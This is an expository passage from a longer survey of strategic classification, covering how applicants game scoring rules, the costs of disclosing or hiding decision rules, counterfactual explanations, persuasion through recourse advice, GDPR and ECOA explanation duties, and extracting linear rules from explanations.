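An example with a single score shows who the extra accuracy makes worse off. Applicants' scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and those who start with 0.6 or more are qualified. An applicant gains 1 from being accepted and loses 5 for each full unit they raise their score, so nobody raises it by more than 0.2. Raising a score doesn't make anyone more qualified.

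If the decision maker ignores gaming and sets the threshold at 0.6, everyone who started at 0.4 or above gets in, so one applicant in five is accepted despite being unqualified. With a threshold of 0.8, only people who started at 0.6 or above find it worthwhile to reach the threshold, so every decision is correct. But qualified people who started between 0.6 and 0.8 have to raise their scores to get in, at an average cost of 0.5.

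Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, call the average cost to qualified people the social burden:

B(f) = E[cost of the cheapest accepted features, given that the person is qualified].

The average covers all qualified people, including those who don't have to do anything. In the example, half of them start at 0.8 or above and count as zero, so the social burden is 0.25.

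| Threshold | Starting scores that get in | Wrong decisions | Social burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 and above | 20% | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.5 and above | 10% | 0.06 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 and above | 0% | 0.25 |

Milli and colleagues prove that this trade-off is general. They assume that applicants need more effort the more likely to succeed they want to look, and no effort to look less likely. Every rule is then equivalent to a threshold on the probability of a good outcome. To be more accurate than if it ignored gaming, a decision maker has to raise that threshold, which never makes acceptance easier for anyone. So any such gain in accuracy increases the social burden. The rule that Hardt and colleagues look for is the most accurate, and it also has the highest burden of all the rules worth considering.

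Milli and colleagues argue that earlier work studied almost only the two extremes, ignoring gaming or guarding against it completely, and that most institutions should choose something in between. The example supports this, because raising the threshold from 0.6 to 0.7 removes half of the errors but imposes only a quarter of the full burden. Raising it from 0.7 to 0.8 imposes the other three quarters.

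In this example, people waste the same total effort whether the threshold is 0.6 or 0.8. At 0.6, the effort averages 0.5 each among unqualified people who started between 0.4 and 0.6, and at 0.8 it averages the same among an equal number of qualified people. Similarly, Milli and colleagues note that in American consumer credit, even creditworthy people open credit lines just to improve their scores.

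### When one group can respond more cheaply

So far, all applicants have faced the same costs. In *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan divide applicants into an advantaged group A and a disadvantaged group B, and every change costs group B at least as much as it costs group A. Their main example is the SAT, an American college entrance exam, where richer families can more easily afford coaching and repeat attempts. The decision maker knows both groups' costs but must use the same rule for everyone, as the law often requires.

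Suppose that half of the applicants in the example belong to each group, and that raising a score by a full unit costs 5 in group A and 10 in group B. Members of B will raise their scores by at most 0.1. A threshold of 0.8 classifies A correctly, but shuts out qualified members of B who started between 0.6 and 0.7. Lowering it to 0.7 corrects this, but lets in unqualified members of A who started between 0.5 and 0.6. Any threshold between the two makes some mistakes of both kinds. With all of these thresholds, 5% of decisions are wrong, and every mistake favours a member of A or harms a member of B.

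The decision maker will choose according to which mistake harms it more. A bank that loses more from a default than from turning away a good borrower will set the threshold at 0.8, so all its mistakes will be rejections of qualified people in group B. The social burden will be 0.5 in group B and 0.25 in group A. Milli and colleagues likewise find that the gap in burden between an advantaged and a disadvantaged group widens as the institution becomes more accurate.

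Hu and colleagues show that subsidising group B, for example by paying for its members' exam coaching, can leave both groups worse off. Suppose the decision maker is a college that would rather admit a weak student than miss a good one, so it starts with a threshold of 0.7. It then pays half of group B's costs, which brings them down to 5 per unit. Because both groups now respond alike, the college can raise the threshold to 0.8 and make no mistakes. This benefits the college but nobody in either group. A member of B who started at 0.65 used to pay 0.5 to get in and now pays 0.75, even with the subsidy. A member of A with the same starting score used to pay 0.25 and now also pays 0.75.

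The outcome depends on what the subsidy pays for. In *To Give or Not to Give?* (2025), the subsidy lowers the cost of genuine recourse but not the cost of manipulation. As the subsidy rises, both groups' costs and the gap between them approach zero. A college that paid for teaching instead of exam tricks would also have less reason to raise its threshold, because students with higher scores would know more.

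### Measuring the costs of gaming in Kenya

To use this theory, a decision maker has to know how hard it is for people to change each feature. In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) measured this in a field experiment in Nairobi and then tested rules that account for it.

The experiment was modelled on digital credit, in which lenders decide whom to lend to based on data about how people use their phones. At the time, 27% of Kenyan adults had an outstanding loan of this kind. Borrowers were already gaming these systems. One fraudster used 30 SIM cards to work out a lender's rule over several months, then took $30,000 in one day.

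Financial regulations prevented Björkegren and colleagues from making loans, so they had 1,557 people install an app that recorded their phone use and paid them if it resembled that of a certain type of person. The researchers preregistered the design with the AEA RCT Registry.

In the early weeks, the app paid for one behaviour at a time, chosen at random. For example, a participant might earn 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call. The responses were used to estimate how hard each behaviour was to change. By these estimates, a typical person paid one cent per text would send about 30 more texts a week, but one paid a cent per outgoing call would make only about two more calls. Incoming calls are even harder to change, since somebody else has to make them. People at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy to change their behaviour as those at the 10th.

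### How a strategy-robust rule weighs features

The rules in this experiment are weighted sums with no threshold. They pay each person α + βx, where x is some behaviour, such as the number of texts sent. Björkegren and colleagues assume that changing x by an amount d costs cd²/2, so each further text takes more effort than the last. A person who would naturally send x texts maximises payment minus cost by sending

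x* = x + β/c.

An ordinary regression chooses α and β to make α + βx as close as possible to the true value y in the existing data. The strategy-robust estimator puts x* in place of x and minimises the average of

(y − α − βx*)².

With several behaviours, β becomes a list of weights and c a table of costs. β now appears twice, as the weight on the behaviour and as the reason people change it.

If everyone changed their behaviour by the same amount, the decision maker could correct for it by subtracting a constant. This doesn't fully work when people respond differently. Suppose the rule pays 1 cent per text, and c is 0.1 for half of the people and 0.5 for the other half. The first half send 10 extra texts and the second half send 2, so their payments rise by 10 cents and 2 cents. Subtracting the average rise of 6 cents leaves everyone's payment wrong by 4 cents. If the rule pays half a cent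 per text instead, the two halves send 5 and 1 extra texts, and their payments rise by 2.5 and 0.5 cents. Subtracting the average of 1.5 cents then leaves an error of 1 cent, so halving the weight cuts the error to a quarter.

The estimator therefore puts less weight on a behaviour if people can easily change it, some more easily than others. It can also put more weight on the behaviour if the people who find it easy to change are the ones the decision maker is looking for. For the same reason, a certificate that only reliable borrowers find easy to get can be useful to a bank.

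Björkegren and colleagues found that dropping every feature people can easily change can throw away useful information. For instance, the average battery level of a person's phone was among the better predictors in their data, but also among the easiest to manipulate. In their simulations, giving such features less weight worked better than leaving them out.

The adjustments could be small. The standard rule for guessing income paid participants 0.63 cents for each outgoing call and 0.07 cents for each text received, and deducted 0.40 cents for each text sent. The strategy-robust rule paid 0.54 cents for each outgoing call and deducted only 0.11 cents for each text sent. It paid nothing for texts received and added a deduction for evening texts, which are harder to manipulate.

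### What happened when participants saw the rule

In the last part of the experiment, the app offered up to 1,000 shillings to people whom it classified as, for example, high earners or highly intelligent. Each participant was assigned at random to a standard or a strategy-robust rule, and to see the rule or not. Those who didn't see it were told only what the app was predicting and how much they could earn.

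The other participants saw the whole formula. The online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026) gives an example in which the payment would be 200 shillings, minus 1 for every 10 texts sent and another 1 for every 10 evening texts, plus 5 for every 10 calls made. Participants could also move sliders to see what different amounts of calling and texting would earn them. Nobody received a counterfactual such as "if you had made 20 more calls, we would have classified you as a high earner".

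The table shows the typical error in the payments, in dollars, averaged over all the characteristics that the app tried to guess.

| Rule | Hidden | Published |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.78 | 4.64 |
| Strategy-robust | 3.71 | 4.13 |

Publishing the standard rule increased its error by 23%. Publishing a strategy-robust rule instead increased the error by only 9.3% compared with the hidden standard rule. These estimates are rough, with standard errors of 5.9 and 4.2 percentage points. Among published rules, the strategy-robust ones had 11% less error than the standard ones, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.021). For the income rule alone, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

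The published strategy-robust rule had 11% more error than its own hidden version. The 9.3% figure slightly understates this increase because strategy-robust rules also did a little better than the standard ones when hidden.

Björkegren and colleagues predicted much more damage to the standard rule than occurred when participants could see it. Based on the measured costs, they expected an error of $7.78, but the actual error was $4.64. Their prediction for the strategy-robust rule was much closer, at $4.02 against an actual $4.13. So their model was useful for choosing a rule, but a bank that used it to decide whether to publish its existing rule would have greatly overestimated the damage.

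Participants responded to the formula, though not precisely. Among those who saw it, about 75% of the estimated changes in behaviour went in the direction that paid, but only 17% did so by a statistically significant amount. Among those who didn't see it and had to guess what a high earner's phone use looks like, 39% of the changes went in the right direction.

Lending differs from this experiment in several ways. Phone use explained only about 3% of the variation in income or intelligence scores, so there wasn't much accuracy to lose. The payments rose gradually with each call or text, while a loan applicant gets nothing until they reach the threshold. The app also openly invited people to change their behaviour and gave them a calculator. Real applicants might make less effort to change theirs because no one has suggested it, or more because a mortgage is worth far more than a few dollars.

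Few lenders would run an experiment like this before writing a rule. Björkegren and colleagues tried a cheaper method, asking 171 people, including researchers and online workers, to predict how Kenyans would respond to payments for different behaviours. The costs implied by their answers correlated at only 0.30 with the measured ones. In simulations, a rule based on these guesses still predicted income substantially better than the standard rule did, and intelligence about as well.

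### The Colombian eligibility score

Governments in poorer countries often can't observe people's incomes, so they use a score based on things like housing and possessions to decide who qualifies for help. Camacho and Conover (2011) studied such a score in Colombia. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2018), an earlier version of the Kenya paper, reports their finding that manipulation of the scores reached the equivalent of 7% of the national health and social security budget after local officials learned the rule.

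Here too the whole rule was disclosed, but to officials rather than applicants. Officials can use the rule for many households at once, and they may have their own reasons for wanting people in their area to qualify. In the standard model, each applicant responds alone and bears the full burden of doing so. The Colombian figure is therefore strong evidence that publishing a rule can be expensive, but weaker evidence about what applicants would do by themselves.

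Much of the manipulation was probably fraud. Camacho and Conover mention anecdotes of people hiding their assets or moving them elsewhere, and of families borrowing and lending children. Relying more on features that are hard to actually change won't help much if people can misreport them, and checking the information would help more.

People may also try to manipulate a score that nobody has explained to them. After a census in Indonesia added a question about flat-screen televisions, people underreported owning one by 16% in a follow-up survey. They could guess, without knowing the formula, that a television would make them look less poor.

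### Do people find the best response?

To find the best response, an applicant has to know how much each feature counts, compare that with how hard it is to change, and work out how much to change it. The applicant with four months of savings and one card needs two more cards. If they wrongly think each card counts for three points, they will open one, score 8 and be rejected again. If they think each card counts for one point, they will open five, three more than they need.

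Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2024), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*, extend the standard model to people who misjudge the weights in this way. Some stop short of the threshold, and others go further than they need to. Some do nothing because they wrongly believe they already qualify or have no chance. Others try to reach the threshold when they have already passed it or were never going to reach it.

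Ebrahimi and colleagues show that a bank can lose when its applicants are bad at gaming. If many qualified people stop short of the threshold while unqualified people overshoot it, the bank will make more mistakes than it would with perfectly rational applicants. This matters most for a bank that has raised its threshold to allow for gaming, because it relies on qualified applicants to do enough to pass.

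They also ran user studies in which people responded to a scoring rule with known feature weights. The effort needed to change a feature rose in steps, so putting everything into a single feature was not the best strategy. Participants tended to underestimate the most important feature and overestimate the least important one. The bias grew with more features or more unequal weights. When the weights were similar, some people put too much effort into whichever feature started out lowest, perhaps because it seemed to need the most improvement.

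These results fit what happened in Kenya, where people who saw the formula usually changed their behavior in the direction it rewarded but did less damage than the model predicted. They give reason to doubt that a published rule will immediately become useless. Someone who applies only once has little chance to learn from mistakes, but a fraudster with 30 SIM cards can keep trying until he finds the right response.

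Ebrahimi and colleagues gave their participants information about the weights, not a counterfactual. Neither their study nor the Kenyan and Colombian cases provide direct evidence of how much people game a decision after reading a counterfactual explanation. They might game it more, because the applicant with one card doesn't have to estimate any weights after reading that three cards would have been enough. But the letter is less useful if the bank misjudged which changes are easiest for the applicant. Someone who can't get another card, but has a relative willing to give them money, won't learn from the letter that four more months of savings would also work.

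## How much of the decision rule to disclose

A bank that worries about gaming may prefer to tell applicants as little as possible. The argument for secrecy has three premises.

1. Explanations make gaming cheaper, because applicants who know what the rule rewards don't waste effort on changes that won't help.
2. Gaming makes the bank's decisions less accurate.
3. Applicants can't game a rule that the bank keeps secret.

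Explanations make it easier both to game a decision and to make real improvements. An applicant who learns that eight months of savings would be enough can stop wondering whether to change jobs instead. Whether an explanation mainly helps with gaming or improvement depends on the change described in the letter.

Gaming doesn't always make decisions less accurate. A certificate that only reliable borrowers find worth getting helps the bank identify them, even if they learn nothing from it. And if a bank has raised its threshold to allow for gaming, it will wrongly reject some qualified applicants unless they game too.

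The weakest premise is that people can't respond to a rule that is kept secret. American credit bureaus keep their formulas secret, but anyone can find advice online on how to raise a credit score. In Germany, a campaign called OpenSCHUFA asked the public for data so it could work out the credit bureau SCHUFA's formula. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) uses these examples to argue that people respond to secret rules too, based on what they think the rules are. A bank that doesn't know what people think its rule is can't predict what they will do.

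### The price of opacity

Ghalme and colleagues measure what secrecy does to the decision maker's accuracy. Let f be the rule in use and f̂ the rule that applicants believe is in use. An applicant with features x makes the best response to f̂, which turns x into Δ_f̂(x). If h(x) is the correct decision, the decision maker's error is

err(f, f̂) = P(f(Δ_f̂(x)) ≠ h(x)).

The price of opacity is the error when the rule is hidden minus the error when it is published:

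err(f, f̂) − err(f, f).

If the price is positive, the decision maker would do better to publish.

The earlier single-score example shows how this can happen. Scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, people who start at 0.6 or above are qualified, and nobody raises their score by more than 0.2, so a published threshold of 0.8 makes every decision correct. Suppose the bank hides the threshold and everybody thinks it is 0.79. People who start between 0.59 and 0.79 raise their scores to 0.79 and fall 0.01 short. People who start between 0.79 and 0.8 do nothing because they think they already meet it. The bank therefore rejects every qualified person who started below 0.8, a fifth of all applicants.

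| Actual threshold | Threshold applicants expect | Starting scores that get in | Wrong decisions | Price of opacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 (published) | 0.6 and above | 0% | – |
| 0.8 | 0.79 | 0.8 and above | 20% | +20 points |
| 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.65 and above | 5% | +5 points |
| 0.6 | 0.6 (published) | 0.4 and above | 20% | – |
| 0.6 | 0.59 | 0.6 and above | 0% | −20 points |
| 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.45 and above | 15% | −5 points |

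A belief that is wrong about only 1% of starting scores leads to wrong decisions about 20% of applicants. This happens because applicants who best respond cluster just above where they think the threshold is. Ghalme and colleagues use the term "enlargement set" for the people whose result depends on whether they know the rule. In the second row of the table, this set contains everyone who started between 0.6 and 0.8.

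"Strategic Classification in the Dark" proves that applicants whose outcome depends on whether the decision maker publishes its rule are all accepted if it does and rejected if it doesn't. Secrecy therefore helps the decision maker when these applicants are unqualified and hurts it when they are qualified. The paper calls the increase in error caused by secrecy the "price of opacity". It equals the share of all applicants who are in this group and qualified, minus the share who are in it and unqualified.

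The price of opacity is positive whenever the enlargement set is more than twice as large as the published rule's error. The bank would misclassify the set's unqualified people under the published rule, so their share can't be larger than that rule's error. Most of the people in a set that large must therefore be qualified. The price can also be positive when the set is smaller.

The lower half of the table shows a bank that ignores gaming and leaves its threshold at 0.6. Secrecy helps this bank, because the people who fall short are unqualified. If secrecy stopped people from responding, a hidden threshold of 0.6 would be ideal, since every decision would be correct and nobody would waste effort. Secrecy hurts a bank that raises its threshold because it expects people to respond, since qualified applicants then don't know how far they have to go. The bank could avoid this by setting its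 threshold according to what applicants believe, but it is hard to know what they believe about a hidden threshold.

### Evidence on hidden rules

Ghalme and colleagues tested the effect of hiding the decision rule on 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, a website where people lend to each other. They trained Hardt and colleagues' strategy-robust classifier on six features, such as available credit and number of credit inquiries. Each simulated applicant tried to infer the rule from a sample of other people's features and results. Hiding the rule raised the classifier's error rate by about 9 percentage points when the samples were small, and still by about 4 points when each applicant had 4,096 examples, far more than anyone could get from friends.

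When samples were small, the hidden rule rejected roughly half of the qualified people whom the published rule would have accepted. Ghalme and colleagues also let applicants learn from their actual contacts on the site. One applicant would have got a loan by doing nothing, but almost all of this person's contacts had been turned down, which misled the applicant into changing the wrong things and getting rejected. People with few contacts had less to learn from, so secrecy can favour the well connected.

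The applicants' responses were simulated, and the "correct" decisions were Prosper's own risk ratings rather than records of who repaid. By contrast, in the field experiment in Kenya, where real people responded, the strategy-robust rules made smaller errors when hidden. One likely reason is that the app had no threshold for people to narrowly miss. A lender's rule has such a threshold, but real applicants probably respond less than simulated ones.

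### Disclosing part of the rule

A bank can also publish part of its rule. It might list the features it uses without giving their weights, or say that it doesn't consider collateral. Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Strategic Classification*, study how much a decision maker should reveal. Their applicants start with a probability for each rule that might be in use. The decision maker announces a set of rules that includes the real one, and applicants drop all the others and scale up the remaining probabilities. Each applicant then chooses the features x′ that maximise

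P(the rule accepts x′) − c(x, x′).

Suppose again that the bank uses a single score, with a threshold of 0.7 that it can't change. Applicants think the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.6 to 1.

- If the bank says nothing, raising a score by 0.01 improves the chance of acceptance by at most 2.5 percentage points and costs 5% of what acceptance is worth. Nobody responds, and the bank wrongly rejects the 10% of applicants who start between 0.6 and 0.7.
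- If it publishes the threshold, people who start between 0.5 and 0.6 get in, which also makes 10% of decisions wrong.
- If it says that the threshold is between 0.65 and 0.8, each 0.01 within that range improves the chance by almost 7 points. Anyone who responds will therefore go all the way to 0.8. This is worthwhile only for people who start above 0.6, so the bank makes no mistakes.

The vague announcement has the same effect as publishing a threshold of 0.8, and qualified people lose just as much. Someone who starts at 0.7 has already passed but gives up half the value of a loan to reach 0.8. A bank free to change its threshold could set it at 0.8, publish it, and make the same decisions.

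In some cases, though, no published threshold works as well as keeping applicants partly unsure of it. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, scores run from 0 to 2, only people who start with at least 1.9 are qualified, and raising a score by a full point takes as much effort as acceptance is worth. If the decision maker publishes a threshold of 2, the highest possible, everyone who starts at 1 or above raises their score to 2 and is accepted, so 45% of decisions are wrong. Suppose instead that the threshold is 2, but applicants are 90% sure that it is 1.8 and think it is otherwise 2. Going from 1.8 to 2 would improve their chance of acceptance by only 10 percentage points, which is worth raising a score by 0.1 but not by 0.2. Most applicants who raise their score therefore stop at 1.8, only those who start above 1.9 go on to 2, and every decision is correct.

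The decision maker could truthfully announce that the threshold is either 1.8 or 2, and people would go on believing that it is probably 1.8. An applicant who starts at 1 then spends 0.8 to reach 1.8 and is rejected, because the threshold is actually 2. The announcement is unlikely to mislead people for long, because those who were rejected with 1.8 will tell others.

The best policy also depends on which mistakes matter most. For single scores like these, Cohen and colleagues prove that publishing the rule always minimises the share of qualified people who get rejected. But publishing lets in at least as large a share of unqualified people as saying nothing does. A bank that mainly fears defaults therefore has more reason to stay silent than a college that mainly fears missing good students.

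Finding the best announcement is NP-hard if applicants can have any beliefs, so no known algorithm solves every large case efficiently. An efficient method exists if applicants consider every threshold on a given list equally likely. In both cases, the decision maker has to know what applicants believe, and few lenders have asked them.

### Choosing which counterfactuals to give

A counterfactual explanation also reveals part of the decision rule, because it shows one set of feature values that leads to acceptance. The decision maker chooses which set to show, and Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez treat this choice as a way to increase the decision maker's profit.

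In their model, the bank picks a set of at most k accepted points and shows each rejected applicant one of them. The limit protects the bank's trade secrets, since enough counterfactuals would reveal the whole rule. The applicant makes the change if acceptance is worth at least what the change costs, and otherwise does nothing. If P(y = 1 | x) is the chance that someone with features x repays, and γ is the chance at which a loan breaks even, the bank's expected profit from lending to this person is

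P(y = 1 | x) − γ.

The bank wants the k points that give the highest total profit after everyone has responded. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez prove that finding them is NP-hard. This is difficult because the points appeal to different but overlapping groups of applicants, and the number of possible combinations is enormous.

A greedy method does fairly well. It starts with no counterfactuals and keeps adding the one that increases profit most. Suppose the bank may use two, and there are six equally profitable groups of rejected applicants. Counterfactual A would persuade groups 1 to 4, B would persuade groups 1, 2 and 5, and C would persuade groups 3, 4 and 6. The greedy method picks A first, then B or C, for a total of five groups. The best choice is B and C, which would persuade all six.

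The greedy method always achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the highest possible profit. This is because adding a counterfactual never reduces the profit, and adds less the more counterfactuals the bank already has.

A bank can make still more if it chooses its rule and its counterfactuals together. The best rule then rejects some applicants who would have been profitable, because the bank expects them to respond by becoming more profitable. Finding the best combination is also NP-hard. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez use a randomised version of the greedy method, which has a weaker guarantee of 1/e, or about 37%.

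Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez tested both methods on credit card data and on records of loans that the online lender LendingClub had accepted between 2007 and 2018. Both methods earned the bank more than giving no explanations or giving the counterfactuals that required the least change from applicants. On the lending data, a few counterfactuals produced most of the gain, and choosing the rule as well still raised earnings when applicants often saw somebody else's counterfactual too. On the credit card data, the greedy method chose no counterfactuals for people over 60, because other age groups had more applicants to persuade. Requiring counterfactuals for every age group corrected this.

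They suggest that such results may persuade decision makers to be more open. But all the profits depend on the assumption that P(y = 1 | x) stays the same when people change their features, which rules out gaming. Suppose past borrowers with four months of savings and three cards repaid 85% of the time, and a loan breaks even at 80%. The method will count an applicant who opens two cards to match this profile as a gain of 0.05. If this applicant still has a 70% chance of repaying, the bank loses 0.10. The experiments therefore show how a bank should choose among counterfactuals that lead to real improvement, but not that giving explanations is profitable when applicants can game the rule.

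### Recourse as persuasion

A bank can also influence applicants by recommending an action without saying whether it will work. *Bayesian Persuasion for Algorithmic Recourse* (Harris, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2021) analyses this using Bayesian persuasion, an economic model in which one party chooses what information to reveal in order to influence another.

In their example, the bank wants an applicant to pay off debt. The applicant doesn't know the threshold, so paying off the debt may get them the loan, may be unnecessary, or may not be enough. Before training its model, the bank announces how it will choose its recommendations. It always recommends paying off the debt in the first case, and does so with probability q in the other two.

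Let p be the chance that paying off the debt makes the difference, and let c be its cost as a fraction of what the loan is worth. The applicant will still follow the recommendation if q is no more than

p(1 − c) / (c(1 − p)),

or 1 if this is larger than 1. For example, let p = 0.2 and c = 0.5, which gives q = 0.25. In 100 cases like this, the bank gives the recommendation in all 20 where it makes the difference and in 20 of the other 80. Somebody who receives it knows that it has a 50% chance of making the difference, which is just enough to justify the cost.

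So 40 people pay off their debt. Only the 20 who needed to would have done so if the bank had published the rule, and nobody would have if it had said nothing. Harris and colleagues prove that the decision maker's advantage over both publishing the rule and saying nothing can be almost as large as possible. In their simulations, which were based on 9,282 home-equity borrowers but used invented actions and costs, the advantage was larger when applicants were less certain about the rule.

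Harris and colleagues emphasise that persuasion never makes the applicant worse off on average, which is true compared with getting no advice. In the example, however, 20 people gain half the value of a loan and 20 lose the same amount, so applicants as a group gain nothing. If the bank had published the rule, the first 20 would have gained and nobody would have lost. Paying off debt may be good for people in other ways, but the same method would work for any action the bank wants, including one that benefits only the bank.

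Applicants in the model must know the bank's policy for giving advice and calculate how likely the advice is to help them. The model also assumes that they don't compare letters. Real applicants who trust the bank may follow recommendations that the model's applicants would ignore, which would let the bank mislead them more often.

### Explanations that lead applicants to harm themselves

An honest explanation can also leave an applicant worse off. Many explanation methods describe a complicated model with a simpler one, called a surrogate. In *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (Vo, Chau and colleagues, 2026), an insurer calculates a customer's risk score as x², where x is some feature of the customer. A customer with x = 5 has a score of 25. The insurer explains the model to this customer with the straight line that best fits the curve at that point, 10x − 25.

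According to the line, the score falls by 10 for each unit the customer takes off x. Each of the first three units takes effort equivalent to 9 points, and lowering x quickly becomes harder after that. The customer therefore lowers x by three units, which takes effort equivalent to 27 points, and expects the score to fall by 30. It actually falls by only 21, from 25 to 4, so the customer ends up 6 points worse off.

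A surrogate that approximates a curved model with a straight line can be accurate for small changes but exaggerate the benefit of a large one. Vo and colleagues prove that a surrogate is safe for all applicants, however difficult each change is for them, only if it never exaggerates the benefit of a change that would really help. Common methods such as LIME and SHAP don't guarantee this. In a simulation with 100 people and a single curved model, LIME led 95% of them to make themselves worse off, and a more detailed approximation did so for 49%. The percentages depend on the curve that Vo and colleagues chose, so they don't indicate how often real LIME explanations cause harm.

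Vo and colleagues recommend giving applicants an action together with the result that the model would predict for them afterwards, as a counterfactual explanation does. Applicants can then ignore the advice if the benefit doesn't justify the effort or expense. In the simulation, this harmed nobody, even though the actions were chosen at random. It also prevents the kind of persuasion that Harris and colleagues describe, because someone who knows their present result and the result after paying off debt won't pay it off if the result would be no better.

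Such recommendations can also replace any other harmless explanation. If a surrogate or a published rule would lead someone to make a change that leaves them no worse off, the decision maker can get the same response by recommending that change. To do so, it must know enough about applicants to tell apart those who would respond differently. Three people with identical records who differ in how hard they find each change might respond to a published rule in three ways, but given a single recommendation, they can only follow it or do nothing.

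The guarantee that nobody will harm themselves is nearly true by definition. It holds only if applicants either follow the advice completely or stay as they are, and if the model doesn't change before they reapply. Someone who reads that four more months of savings would be enough, but manages only two, has spent 6 units of effort and still gets rejected. The guarantee also doesn't protect someone who takes the letter as a hint and tries something else.

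The definition of harm here also includes only the benefit of a more favorable prediction and the effort or expense of getting it, not what happens afterwards. Advice to open two credit cards passes the test even if the applicant later defaults.

### Advice that serves the decision maker

Even if advice is harmless in this sense, the bank can choose it for its own benefit. An applicant who values the loan at 15 units of effort would come out 13 units ahead with the two cards and 3 units ahead with the four months of savings. A bank that recommends saving protects its profit at the applicant's expense, at least in the short term.

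Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez answer the objection that this is selfish by arguing that the more demanding change improves applicants' finances more and is likely to be better for them in the long run. That is a reasonable defence of advising people to save, but it is less convincing when a bank tries to make applicants improve further by rejecting people it could profitably lend to, since those people could have had the loan without changing anything.

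In experiments by Vo and colleagues, the decision maker chose advice that made its predictions more accurate. On German credit data, this advice gave an F1 score of 0.90 (a measure of accuracy in which 1 is perfect), compared with 0.84 to 0.86 for three versions of ordinary counterfactuals. In the simulation, 84% of applicants followed the chosen advice, while all followed the ordinary counterfactuals.

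A dishonest decision maker can go further and build a model that makes the usual counterfactual methods give misleading results, as *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2021) shows. Many methods start from the applicant's features and make small adjustments that each improve the result, until no small adjustment helps. The counterfactual they reach may be far from the one that requires the least change, and starting from slightly different features can lead to a different counterfactual.

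Slack and colleagues imagine a lender that wants to favour men without an auditor noticing. The lender trains its model in two stages, together with a small secret change to the applicant's data.

1. It looks for a small change that gets rejected men accepted, or nearly so, while keeping the model accurate.
2. It adjusts the model so that the ordinary search gives men and women equally costly advice, while a search that starts from a man's altered data finds something much cheaper.

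In one example, a lender can secretly add half a year to a man's age before running the search, then send him advice that requires smaller changes than the ordinary advice would. An auditor who compares only the ordinary advice will find that men and women have to make changes of similar size.

On data about loans and violent crime, the secret change reduced the effort that the advice required of the favoured group by a factor of 2 to 20, with no loss of accuracy. Starting the search from slightly random points, letting it change fewer features, and using simpler models all made the manipulation harder. The attack works only on methods that search by small steps, but it shows that an auditor can't establish that a model is fair just by comparing the letters the model produces. Even an honest bank that uses a small-step search may send people advice much more demanding than necessary.

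### What the law requires

The law limits how much a decision maker can keep secret. In the European Union, Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this right in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract because an automated assessment by the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated the customer's credit standing as insufficient. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must enable the person "to understand and challenge the automated decision".

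The company has to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of their personal data it used and how. Handing over a complex formula isn't enough, because most people couldn't understand it. The Court suggested it might be enough to tell the customer to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result.

This is very close to a counterfactual explanation, but the Court wanted it to help people understand and challenge decisions, not to help them get accepted next time. The Court didn't require the company to name the easiest change, or one that would make the customer more creditworthy. A bank that explains its decisions this way can still choose which changes to mention.

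A company also can't refuse to explain a decision just by claiming that the information is a trade secret. It has to give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's and decides how much the customer may see. National law can't automatically deny access whenever a trade secret is involved.

Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that rejects an applicant must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that they have a right to ask for them. It isn't enough to say that the applicant failed to reach the required score or didn't meet the lender's internal standards.

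A lender can comply without publishing its formula or telling applicants what would reverse the decision. A counterfactual alone may not be enough to comply, because it can leave out the main reason for the rejection.

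## Copying the rule: pooled explanations, intermediaries and AI assistants

A bank can meet these legal duties without publishing its formula. But every counterfactual explanation reveals something about it, and people who compare enough explanations can work out the rest. The number they need depends on how the bank chooses its counterfactuals.

Suppose the bank reports the accepted point closest to the applicant in straight-line distance, even if that point includes a fraction of a card. It tells the applicant with four months of savings and one card that 4.8 months and 2.6 cards would have been enough, an increase of 0.8 months and 1.6 cards. The shortest path to a straight boundary meets it at a right angle, so these increases are in proportion to the weights, 1 for savings and 2 for cards. The threshold is then 4.8 + 2 × 2.6 = 10. An applicant who knows how the bank measures distance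 can therefore work out the whole rule from one letter.

Now suppose the bank reports the smallest change to a single feature. The same applicant learns that four months and three cards would have been enough. That fits the real rule, but also one that counts a card the same as a month and requires 7 points. A second applicant, with six months and no cards, learns that six months and two cards would have been enough. The applicants can work out the rule only by comparing their letters. Two extra months make up for one card fewer, so a card must count twice as much as a month.

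### How many letters it takes

*Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (Otto, Kurtz and colleagues, 2026) proves general versions of these results for rules that weigh p features. One counterfactual is enough to locate the boundary if the distance measure is smooth, as straight-line distance is. If the measure adds up absolute changes instead, p + 1 counterfactuals (21 letters for a rule with 20 features) are normally enough, provided the person asking can choose the starting profiles.

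This is because the points at a given straight-line distance from the applicant form a circle, and only one straight line can touch a circle at a given point without cutting into it. The points at a given total of absolute changes form a diamond. Lines with many different slopes can touch the diamond at a corner without cutting into it, so the letter doesn't reveal the slope. The measure Wachter and colleagues recommended is of this type, so it reveals less than straight-line distance does.

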